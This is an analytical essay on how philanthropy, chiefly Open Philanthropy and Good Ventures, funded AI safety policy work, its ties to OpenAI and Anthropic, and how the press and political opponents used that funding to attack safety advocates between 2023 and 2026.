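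Open Philanthropy published *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) the month before it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The piece said that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures held a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked new donors to correct the two funders' blind spots. As an example from technical research, it acknowledged that Open Philanthropy's staff had been slow to act on the view that more capable AI systems made safety research more productive. The staff were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of this research.

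The staff also claimed that they could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollars Good Ventures spent on AI safety. That ratio would be close to one if money reached the best projects regardless of who gave it, so a ratio of two to five implies that good projects lacked money because the main donor was unwilling or badly placed to fund them. The organisation was looking for donors, so its estimate may be too high, but the claim is an unusually direct admission that one donor's limits were affecting the field.

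Conservative groups were one of the gaps. Muehlhauser confirmed in late 2024 that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said that his team recommended such groups to other donors, and that millions of dollars were available but good proposals were scarcer than money. His critic thought that founders who knew the largest donor's limits would never start conservative groups, which would also explain a shortage of proposals. Muehlhauser described most people in AI policy as left of centre, with left-of-centre contacts, which was a handicap in a year when Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

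Some of the gaps had a better justification. Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups benefit from donors who suit their political setting, so a conservative group gains from having visibly conservative donors and a European group from having European ones. A group could therefore be right to turn down a grant from Good Ventures.

Other critics object that the whole network overlooks some issues. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress has a very short attention span for technology. Raji feared that attention to extinction would draw lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss both extinction and these issues. Campos and Schiff provide some evidence for RAND's position, describing sections on AI ethics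 as overwhelmingly common in governments' AI strategy documents. But those documents don't show which bills would pass, which was Venkatasubramanian's worry.

It is also unclear how much of the field's common outlook came from its funding. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture", but they trace this uniformity partly to the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason better. That community's central ideas were circulating before Open Philanthropy built its AI programme, so the funder probably reinforced a shared culture more than it created one.

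Once a view becomes established in this field, results are unlikely to change it. An environmental funder can check water quality or carbon emissions. Campos and Schiff point out that a funder trying to prevent an extinction has no past cases to learn from, and if the disaster never comes, the funder can't tell whether its grants helped. Disagreement from other funders therefore has to partly substitute for evidence, but there were few other funders.

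### When the donor changes its mind

A donor's scandal can hurt its grantees, as the collapse of FTX showed, and so can a change in its priorities. By late 2024 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had supported, including the rationalist community and its website LessWrong, programmes for high-school students, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the field's oldest organisation. Good Ventures did not need the agreement of Open Philanthropy's staff to do this. The 99.5% approval rate for staff recommendations overstates their influence in these areas, because staff could no longer usefully recommend such grants to Good Ventures.

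The harm from this depended on whether other donors stepped in. Muehlhauser said his organisation had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to work on catastrophic risks in the previous year, some of it to groups that Good Ventures had left. His critic estimated that Good Ventures still provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and believed that most projects it passed over found no other funder. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, particularly for AI policy, and the critic admitted knowing little about that area. Policy groups may therefore have been safer than other grantees. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at least, was still operating in March 2026.

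Grantees have started to protect themselves. According to Coefficient Giving, many of its strongest grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A group with such a limit can accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures for each new dollar it raises elsewhere. The limit reduces the group's dependence but also keeps it from growing quickly on Good Ventures' money alone.

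### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with closer ties between the two organizations. Karnofsky, of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's company Asana in 2016, and in 2023 Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

People worried about AI risk still argue about the grant, and Campos and Schiff describe both positions. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so accelerated the technology that Open Philanthropy feared. Defenders say OpenAI would have raised the same sum elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over OpenAI's approach to safety. Neither side can observe what OpenAI would have done without the money.

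The links to Anthropic have changed considerably since 2023.

| Person | Link in October 2023 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | Had invested in 2021 and promised to put any returns into philanthropy | Moved the stake, estimated at $500 million in 2025, into a non-profit vehicle |
| Jaan Tallinn | Had led the same 2021 investment round | Still named Anthropic as his most prominent investment in 2024; size of stake not public |
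| Luke Muehlhauser | One of four board members, with no financial interest | Left the board in 2024 |
| Jason Matheny | One of five members of the trust that helps choose the board | Left the trust in December 2023 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy; married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei | Works at Anthropic and holds stock options and stock units |

The two largest sources of AI safety grants, Moskovitz and Tallinn, thus both had money in Anthropic. *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025), in the Estonian business newspaper Äripäev, reports that Tallinn's $124 million round valued the company at $623 million. By September 2025 it was worth $183 billion. Tallinn himself pointed out that later rounds had diluted his share.

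Moskovitz has largely kept his promise about the returns. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) describes the vehicle's purpose as reinvesting them. This removes the motive of private profit, but the couple's philanthropy still benefits if the stake gains value. If the $500 million estimate used the $183 billion valuation, the stake would be worth about $4 billion at the $1.5 trillion listing price, before dilution. That would fund Good Ventures' AI grants for about four years at the roughly $1 billion a year expected for 2026. A law that halved Anthropic's value would then cost the philanthropy about $2 billion, a small part of the roughly $21 billion the couple had for giving but more than most foundations ever hold.

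Muehlhauser's and Matheny's departures removed the two ties that ethics experts would find hardest to accept, because both men influenced public policy while helping to oversee a company. Matheny's post on Anthropic's trust mattered because the trust can elect most of the company's board. The trust still consists of five people with no financial stake, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

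Karnofsky moved the other way, from the field's main funder to Anthropic, a company that the funder's grantees scrutinise, and he led the 2026 rewriting of its safety policy. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Daniela Amodei's disclosed holding includes options and stock units in the name of Karnofsky, her husband. He no longer makes grants, so any influence he has on Coefficient Giving now runs through former colleagues. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its work, and promises to handle such situations openly. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

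*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a March 2026 essay, discusses what happens when a company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could be a major source of donations for its potential outside reviewers. Transformer found that these organisations had very different rules on accepting industry money. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI accepts money from large AI labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

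### The 2023 licensing proposals

Most of these ties were involved in the push to license developers of the most advanced AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on such systems, and several people supported by Open Philanthropy favoured the idea.

On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by eBay's founder. The plan was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He said the plan was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson said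 this was because the document was not final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about AI and biological weapons, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony including Alstott's had underscored his fear of the technology.

Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of CNAS and OpenAI's Altman also favoured it.

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for AI work in the same month as Alstott's email. Alstott had already taken a detailed plan to dozens of offices by 19 April, so a grant that month probably did not cause him to write it. He had also worked with Matheny in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy seems more likely to have selected people who already worried about the same dangers, as Matheny and Alstott did, than to have instructed them.

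If the network had been working for the companies, Anthropic should have welcomed licensing, but its co-founder Jack Clark objected in a June post that licensing "looks like picking winners". One post is weak evidence of what the company privately wanted, and Anthropic declined to discuss its policy goals on the record. Still, a firm whose backers included the field's two largest donors had publicly disagreed with Matheny, who joined its trust three months later. OpenAI's support for licensing fits the critics' account better, although its strongest link to Open Philanthropy was a grant made six years earlier.

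Whether licensing would have helped those companies is a separate question. Raji's claim that it would entrench them relies on the fact that much of the cost of complying with such rules is fixed. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would take 2% of the income of a firm earning $1 billion and all the income of a firm earning $20 million. Levine replied that smaller competitors would be better off, but this depended on the rules covering only the most dangerous systems.

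Levine's argument holds for start-ups content to stay below the threshold, while Raji's holds for those that want to cross it and compete with the leaders, which is the competition she wanted to protect. Levine's exemption would also have shrunk if the threshold had stayed at its 2023 level, because cheaper computing would have brought more small firms over it each year.

Congress did not enact the licensing plan. Alstott's request for secrecy may have hurt the proposal more than his funding did, because once his email became public, a RAND researcher's ordinary policy advice looked like something its supporters wanted to hide.

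## How did press and opponents use the funding against AI safety advocates?

Politico made Alstott's email public on 13 October 2023 in Brendan Bordelon's article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had already published some of the grants Bordelon described, including funding for the first Horizon fellows. He presented the fellows, the think tanks, Moskovitz's investments and the licensing plans as one network that was pushing officials to prioritize an "AI apocalypse", and he suggested that AI companies with ties to the network might profit.

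Over the next three years, two groups that wanted opposite things from Congress used the funding to criticize AI safety advocates. Researchers on the harms of existing AI systems, such as bias and loss of privacy, wanted more regulation of those harms and said Open Philanthropy's money was crowding them out. Investors and officials who opposed regulation said the money had been used to manufacture fear.

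### The Politico article and its first retellings

Politico relied mostly on the researchers. Raji called the focus on speculative harms "almost like a caricature" of reality. Venkatasubramanian called it "speculative science fiction" and asked what the claims rested on and how likely they were to come true. He also said the network was "all kind of hidden", so lawmakers might not notice its conflicts of interest. He compared it to the people former Google head Eric Schmidt had paid to place around Washington.

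The researchers had begun to organise too. In late September 2023, several civil society groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Citizen, held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this loose alliance was badly outmatched by a network she described as organised and "homogenous in their ideology".

The article also gave a less dramatic explanation for the network's growth, which the early retellings left out. The network's supporters and critics both told Politico that Washington had too few staff who understood technology, so offices welcomed anyone who did.

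Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune, in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Politico had not used that word, and it had found the fellows' names on Horizon's website. Lazzaro also treated the fellowships as a form of Silicon Valley lobbying, alongside the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. Politico had not reported that any of these companies paid for Horizon.

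The New American, a conservative magazine, went further and claimed that companies were financing AI fears to win policies "favorable to their bottom line". It also misreported Open Philanthropy's $5.2 million grant to the Center for AI Safety as $5.2 billion, more than the roughly $4 billion that Open Philanthropy had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give to all causes by November 2025. The article ended by comparing the grants to the authoritarian tactic of cultivating fear to justify more control. Experts quoted by Politico had complained that the network might weaken regulation of existing systems. Within weeks, the magazine was using their words to argue against regulation in general.

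### RAND and the executive order

In mid-December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October. Section 4 of the order required companies developing the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. According to the article's summary, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role* (2023), RAND researchers were "a driving force" behind these requirements, and RAND had taken more than $15 million that year from a group financed by a Facebook co-founder.

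RAND did not deny helping with Biden's executive order. According to a letter to RAND that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's role, and the order contained all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September. Politico reported that RAND provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, while a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports RAND's defence that it exists to research important topics and share the results.

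One AI researcher told Politico that RAND had proposed key provisions instead of helping the administration carry out its own priorities. The researcher said this turned RAND from a "technical assistance operation" into an "influence operation", a remark quoted by the conservative site Liberty Nation. The distinction is fair but hard to apply here, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the same White House and were advising former colleagues who probably already shared many of their priorities.

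There is strong evidence that RAND influenced the order, but only weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's money influenced RAND's advice. The order's reporting rules were also much weaker than the licensing Alstott had proposed in April.

The most awkward evidence came from RAND's own staff. Politico obtained a recording of a meeting at which some employees worried about the organisation's AI work. *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023) summarised their fear that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. These employees had little reason to attack their employer, so their concern deserves some weight. But they were worried about RAND's direction, and did not describe anyone changing a study's findings.

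Later accounts disagreed about the size of the gifts. The Daily Beast's opinion article *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* used RAND's role to attack the new US AI Safety Institute and put Open Philanthropy's funding at $25 million. That figure is closer to the $26.7 million in Good Ventures' tax return than Politico's is, though part of the money was for biosecurity.

The AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency. On 14 December 2023, six leading members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about its planned research grants. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency would fund two outside groups, apparently without a competition. The lawmakers wrote that AI safety research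 often came from groups that "hide behind secrecy" and gave no evidence for their claims.

The letter named neither group. Two unnamed people told Politico that one was RAND and that the committee was concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. A committee spokesperson would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved. The letter's footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. The lawmakers' written complaint was about competition and evidence, and the reported concern about Open Philanthropy rests on anonymous sources.

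### Did the money crowd out other concerns?

Bordelon explained the crowding-out argument more fully in his interview with Schreckinger. He said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the subject it wanted grantees to study, but that so much money was available for that subject that think tanks came to say the same thing, creating an echo chamber. He also said it was hard to get doubters in Washington to go on record. He had direct experience of this, having spent months asking people for quotations, although he named nobody who had refused. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers did speak to Politico for another article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, in which one critic called the money "overwhelmingly lopsided".

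The same article said that "hundreds of millions" of effective altruist dollars had financed a dense network of congressional and agency staff. That figure is too high for the staff alone. Known payments for Horizon through 2022 came to $14.8 million, and adding CSET's $105 million and RAND's $26.7 million brings the total to about $147 million. Reaching hundreds of millions would require counting other work, such as technical safety research.

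The executive order is a partial test of the crowding-out claim, because the critics regarded it as the network's main success. Besides Section 4 on safety and security, it had whole sections on civil rights, privacy, workers and consumers, which should have been missing if attention to catastrophic risk had pushed out everything else. Those sections could still have been shorter or weaker as a result. An executive order can also cover many subjects more easily than Congress can, and Venkatasubramanian's worry was about a bill. Congress passed no broad AI law that could test it.

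Bordelon also reported a theory that talk of the end of civilisation was a deliberate distraction from rules on privacy, bias and copyright that would soon cost companies money. He did not fully endorse it, and he said that even critics thought most of the people involved were "true believers". The two views are compatible, since a company may welcome a sincere movement that it did nothing to create. But in that case the theory explains little about Open Philanthropy's motives, and supporting it would require evidence about the companies.

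In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Each had spent nearly $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of that year. Critics told him that the campaign was a well-funded smokescreen for avoiding regulation and competition. The Center for AI Safety was well funded, having received $9.2 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, but the description fits the Center for AI Policy badly, since that group was appealing to the public for money fifteen months after the article.

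### How philanthropy became "Big Tech"

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, pursued the accusation in July 2024 by writing to the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he asked for details of any staff they had borrowed from outside organisations to carry out the executive order.

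Press coverage shaped these letters. The letter to the National Science Foundation, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, cites Bordelon's October 2023 article as evidence of "reasonable concerns" that fellows were serving their funders. It also cites a New York Post story saying that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz concluded from this that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside.

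His evidence does not show that the money came from industry. Moskovitz ran Asana, which sells office software, and his stake in Anthropic came from one early investment round. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) made the same claim in its title, presenting a private couple's giving as a payment from an industry.

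A figure in Cruz's letter weakens his suspicion about the borrowing scheme. The National Science Foundation had requested money to help support 1,630 positions under the scheme in a single year, while Horizon was paying a little over a dozen AI fellows across Washington in late 2023, so nearly all the agency's borrowed staff must have had other sponsors. The request also shows that the government sometimes paid part of the cost, although Cruz had suggested the scheme was free.

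He had little sympathy for the researchers whose complaints were the basis of Politico's story. In the same letter, he dismissed "algorithmic discrimination" as an alarmist phrase that officials used to justify policing AI. Protection from algorithmic discrimination was one of the main principles of the blueprint that Venkatasubramanian had helped write at the White House.

Cruz's September 2024 letter to RAND focused on the executive order and on what he called the administration's "censorship agenda". He wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy spent Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and the only known payment between it and OpenAI was a grant it gave to OpenAI. Cruz also described Matheny as a current member of Anthropic's trust, nine months after he had left. The letter's figure of $16 million for Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND matches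 the sum of two grants, but that money paid for a graduate school and a centre for China studies as well as work on AI risk.

Late that year Cruz asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says that he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British institute partly funded by Open Philanthropy. He accused it of lobbying American lawmakers and co-hosting a conference in San Francisco without registering as a foreign agent. The criticism now concerned nationality as much as wealth, so evidence about the institute's donors could not rebut it.

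The Washington Examiner returned to these questions in April 2026 with records of Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had obeyed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden", and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The second group of critics got its numbers from a December 2023 essay by Weiss-Blatt, which added up a decade of grants to half a billion dollars. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI and concluded that this "inflated ecosystem" was a "top down" movement with no grassroots support.

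David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, built on her work in November 2025. In a post on X, he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that had spent $1 billion in "propaganda money". His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans.

Sacks's description of a shadow network doesn't fit his source, because Weiss-Blatt had built her original total from public grant data. He also gave Sam Bankman-Fried a leading role, but by McAleese's figures the FTX Future Fund had given about $32 million to AI safety, roughly 3% of $1 billion, and it had collapsed three years earlier. The total exceeds $1 billion only if Buterin's cryptocurrency gift is counted at its market price.

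The poll is even weaker evidence of propaganda. China and the United States differ in their press, politics, economic growth and AI safety charities, and any of these could explain the gap. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter by an opponent of the doomers published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also undercuts the claim. It complains that campaigners test messages to find what will turn people against AI. But it also credits Weiss-Blatt's newsletter for pointing out a British study, and reports that warnings of human extinction had largely failed. If so, the message that most of the $1 billion supported is unlikely to be the cause of Americans' distrust.

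Open Philanthropy replied to Roytburg that scientific progress had greatly improved human well-being and motivated much of its work. It said AI had enormous potential but also carried "unprecedented risks", a view that it said leaders of both parties shared, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. The reply answered the suggestion that Open Philanthropy was hostile to technology but did not address how much of the field depended on its money.

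Matthew Adelstein, a 21-year-old student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, addressed the argument itself. He said that most people's fears about AI, such as cheating, bias and job losses, were "not the ones the billionaires talk about", and that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He also said that some wealthy people's belief in a risk was not evidence against it. He was right about that, but their money may still have given the risk more attention than it deserved.

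### The $43 billion machine

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, published the largest version of the charge in 2026. *The $43 Billion Machine* describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic that has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

| Part of the total | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's grants | $3.9 billion | All its causes, including global health |
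| Political giving | $611 million | Candidates and political groups, with $135 million from Moskovitz |
| Remainder of the money spent | About $1.4 billion | Not itemised in the summary |
| Pledges | $37.8 billion | Future gifts by Anthropic's co-founders to any cause |

The first three amounts assume that the $5.9 billion includes political giving. On that assumption, Coefficient Giving's grants are about two-thirds of the money spent, and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Smith puts Coefficient Giving's total giving since it began at about $7 billion. Even a generous estimate of its AI safety grants through 2025, $1.1 billion, is about a sixth of that.

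In *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti, the group's president, claims that effective altruist groups have spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That description would count spending on malaria nets as support for a left-wing cause. He also says that Anthropic's founders pledged $40 billion "in their fight to manipulate American public opinion". This confirms that the $37.8 billion is their promise to give away most of their wealth, but the pledges do not commit them to spend it on AI policy, let alone on propaganda.

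The sources also describe the 99.8% and $611 million figures in ways that cannot all refer to the same sum. According to the summary, 99.8% of the network's $611 million in political giving went to Democrats. According to the press release, 99.8% is the Democrats' share of donations from Anthropic's founders, board and staff. The New York Post counted AI safety organisations among the recipients of the $611 million.

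The report's claims about Moskovitz's own politics are better supported. It says that his $135 million in political donations all went to Democrats, and he is a well-known Democratic donor. The release also says, without offering evidence, that the network's organisations have blocked the hiring of Republicans. The closest documented fact is that Good Ventures considered itself the wrong funder for some right-of-centre AI policy groups. However, by late 2025 Horizon had placed fellows in more Republican congressional offices than Democratic ones. Republican lawmakers have good reason to distrust Moskovitz's political aims, but much less reason to assume that Horizon fellows share them.

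The Bull Moose Project's press supporters were not very open about funding either. Pixel Envy points out that the New York Post supported the project's report by quoting the head of Build American AI, an industry-backed advocacy group, without telling readers who funded the group.

### The attacks of September 2026

By 2026 critics were making the same charge against journalists. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked the Tarbell fellowship, which pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, the Guardian and NBC News. The Dossier traced a significant part of the fellowship's funding to Open Philanthropy. This resembles the Horizon case, and disclosure would help here too, because readers who see the funder's name beside an article can take it into account.

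In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed with him and published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman endorsed it. The Dossier called this an attempt to create an AI cartel, arguing that smaller firms could not afford to comply with the rules. It described Moskovitz as a "Kamala Harris megadonor" who had directed "untold millions (maybe billions at this point)" to institutions that spread fear of AI.

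Moskovitz's grants had little to do with this part of the argument. In 2023 critics had to infer from investments, friendships and board seats that AI companies wanted the rules. In September 2026 the heads of two leading companies publicly asked for limits, so anyone who suspected them of protecting their own position could examine their proposals directly. The suspicion may be reasonable, but it concerns the two companies' commercial interests and would be just as strong without Open Philanthropy.

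The physician Robert Malone, best known for criticizing Covid vaccines, and his wife Jill made a more careful attack. They argue that the money "builds a field". In their account, a donor pays for the researchers who define a threat, then for the fellowships that train experts, the policy groups that write the rules and the journalists who explain them. Eventually these institutions cite one another, and a philosophical argument begins to look like an independent scientific consensus. The Malones say "none of this requires a conspiracy", since people can sincerely hold a belief while working inside institutions built around it.

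This is the strongest version of the opponents' case, because it fits what Open Philanthropy said about its own aims and doesn't depend on anyone having lied. Its weak point is the word "consensus", because some of the people who warned about extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton, had become authorities on AI without Open Philanthropy's help.

The Malones also criticise the testing group METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had received about $71 million in new commitments over six months, without saying who had given most of it. An outside search of public records matched only one grant to that period, $350,000 from the Packard Foundation, or 0.5% of the total. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but outsiders can't check how it applies the rule without knowing who most of the donors are. It also relies on the companies for free access to the models it tests.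 This complaint holds whatever one thinks of effective altruism, and METR could answer most of it by publishing a list of its donors.

### A shared donor is not the same as coordination

Weiss-Blatt's map, the Bull Moose report and the Malones' article all point to the same names recurring across many organisations. The Malones cite a researcher who worked through more than 25 gigabytes of records to find these names. But any field with a dominant funder will produce this pattern. If one donor supported 280 of a field's 400 groups, a map of the grants would connect 39,060 pairs of groups through that donor, even if none of the groups had ever spoken to another.

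Coordination would leave other traces, such as shared drafts, joint strategy meetings or agreed roles. Alstott's email is a small example. He sent his licensing plan to several members of the Omidyar Network and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff. Overlapping jobs are also better evidence than overlapping donors, because people who hold them can coordinate without a formal plan. In the autumn of 2023, Matheny was running RAND and serving on Anthropic's trust, and Cruz's letter says that Matheny was on Horizon's board a year later.

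The field's public disagreements are evidence on the other side. Open Philanthropy's grantees sometimes pressed for nearly opposite policies, according to Muehlhauser, and groups that wanted to pause AI complained that it would not fund them. The hundreds of organisations on Weiss-Blatt's map include university labs and blogs that share a vocabulary, but one would also expect this of people who had read the same books. A fair test would check whether pairs of groups with a common donor took joint positions more often than pairs with similar views and different donors.

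### What funding can show about the claims themselves

Funding is good evidence of who should have disclosed something to the public and did not. It is also relevant to independence, because a group that relies on one donor has a reason to avoid upsetting that donor. It is weaker evidence of motive, since Moskovitz's promise to put his Anthropic returns into philanthropy removed the most obvious personal gain.

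The funding can't show whether advanced AI is dangerous. For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a certain AI risk is serious, and that an honest report warning of the risk is three times as likely to appear if it is. Reading the report should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Five such reports, each based on separate evidence, would multiply the original odds by 243 and raise the probability to about 96%.

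Suppose the reader learns that one donor paid for all five reports. If the authors repeated one another, the five reports count as one and the probability is 25%. If the donor picked people who would have warned of the risk whether or not it was real, the reports provide no information about it and the probability returns to 10%. It does not fall below 10%, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. The funding can make the funded experts' warnings worthless, but other reasons for concern remain, and a critic who wants to show that the risk is small needs evidence about AI.

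This supports both the Malones' point about false consensus and Adelstein's reply to Sacks. Lawmakers who heard similar warnings from RAND, CSET and CNAS in 2023 should not have counted them as three independent opinions, but the groups' shared funding was not evidence against the warnings.

Funding could be evidence against a claimed danger if well-paid researchers looked for the danger for years and found no sign of it. Bordelon came close to this argument in December 2023, when he said there was not enough evidence to support some fears about the most advanced systems. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so his judgement would need checking against newer research rather than a list of donors.

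### Did the charge change what lawmakers did?

Senator Cruz's letters are the clearest case of an opponent using the press coverage, because they cite it in their footnotes. He drew on the articles for questions to ask and people to name. As a member of the minority in 2024, he could request documents but not compel anyone to hand them over, and the letters did not lead to a law restricting privately funded fellows.

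The House committee's letter may have had a more practical effect. NIST had told the committee that it planned to fund two groups, but it later told Politico that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions. The letter likely contributed to that change, but the lawmakers' stated objections would have applied to a think tank with any donor.

In 2023, Representative Ted Lieu said that advanced AI "freaked" him out and called for regulation. By 2024 he was co-chair of the House task force on AI and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down. According to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, he wanted to know "what is the threat or the harm" before legislating. His question echoes the critics' complaint about missing evidence but not their complaint about donors. The article reports his change of mind while describing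 a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, which may have mattered more than any story about Open Philanthropy.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Republicans already opposed it as excessive regulation, so he would almost certainly have revoked it without the reporting on RAND. Congressional offices, including Republican ones, also evidently kept accepting Horizon's fellows after the publicity. Politico identified four senators with Horizon fellows in October 2023, and Horizon's total had reached 15 congressional offices by late 2025, though some of those placements may predate the article.

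The charge seems to have had more influence on how officials talk. In September 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, blamed effective altruism by name for the campaign to slow AI, according to The Dossier. Vice President JD Vance asked why the largest companies were begging for regulation and suggested it might be a "Trojan horse".

The best-documented AI policy decision of 2026 owed more to direct access to the president than to criticism of safety funding. In May, Trump backed away from signing an executive order on AI after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, lobbied him against it. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI. Six months earlier, Sacks had accused billionaires of manufacturing the demand for such rules.

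## Were the other sides of the debate funded more broadly?

Companies' lobbying on AI had a far broader base of funders than AI safety policy work did. More than a thousand organisations paid lobbyists to work on AI in 2025, and none accounted for even 2% of the hires. But when opponents of strict rules set up election committees for 2026, two venture capitalists and one married couple supplied almost all the money that the main network disclosed. Groups that prioritised AI's present harms relied on about a dozen foundations, so their funding was less concentrated than AI safety's but still narrow.

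### Corporate lobbying

Politico's 2024 account of the campaign against strict AI rules named IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political network of the industrialist Charles Koch. Most of them had products or investments at stake. Meta and IBM released AI models that anyone could download, and a licensing system might have restricted such releases. Andreessen Horowitz owned shares in start-ups that built on such models, and Nvidia sold chips to nearly everyone in the industry. Koch's network had less to gain commercially, but it had long funded groups that oppose regulation in general. That makes Koch the nearest equivalent to Moskovitz on that side, though how much he spent on AI is unknown.

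The companies' spending on AI lobbying is also unknown, because US lobbying reports list the subjects a client raised but give one total for all of them (Henshall, 2024). The totals give only an upper limit. According to Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, organisations that lobbied on AI in 2023 spent $957 million on all subjects that year. Meta spent $19.3 million, or 2% of that, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025).

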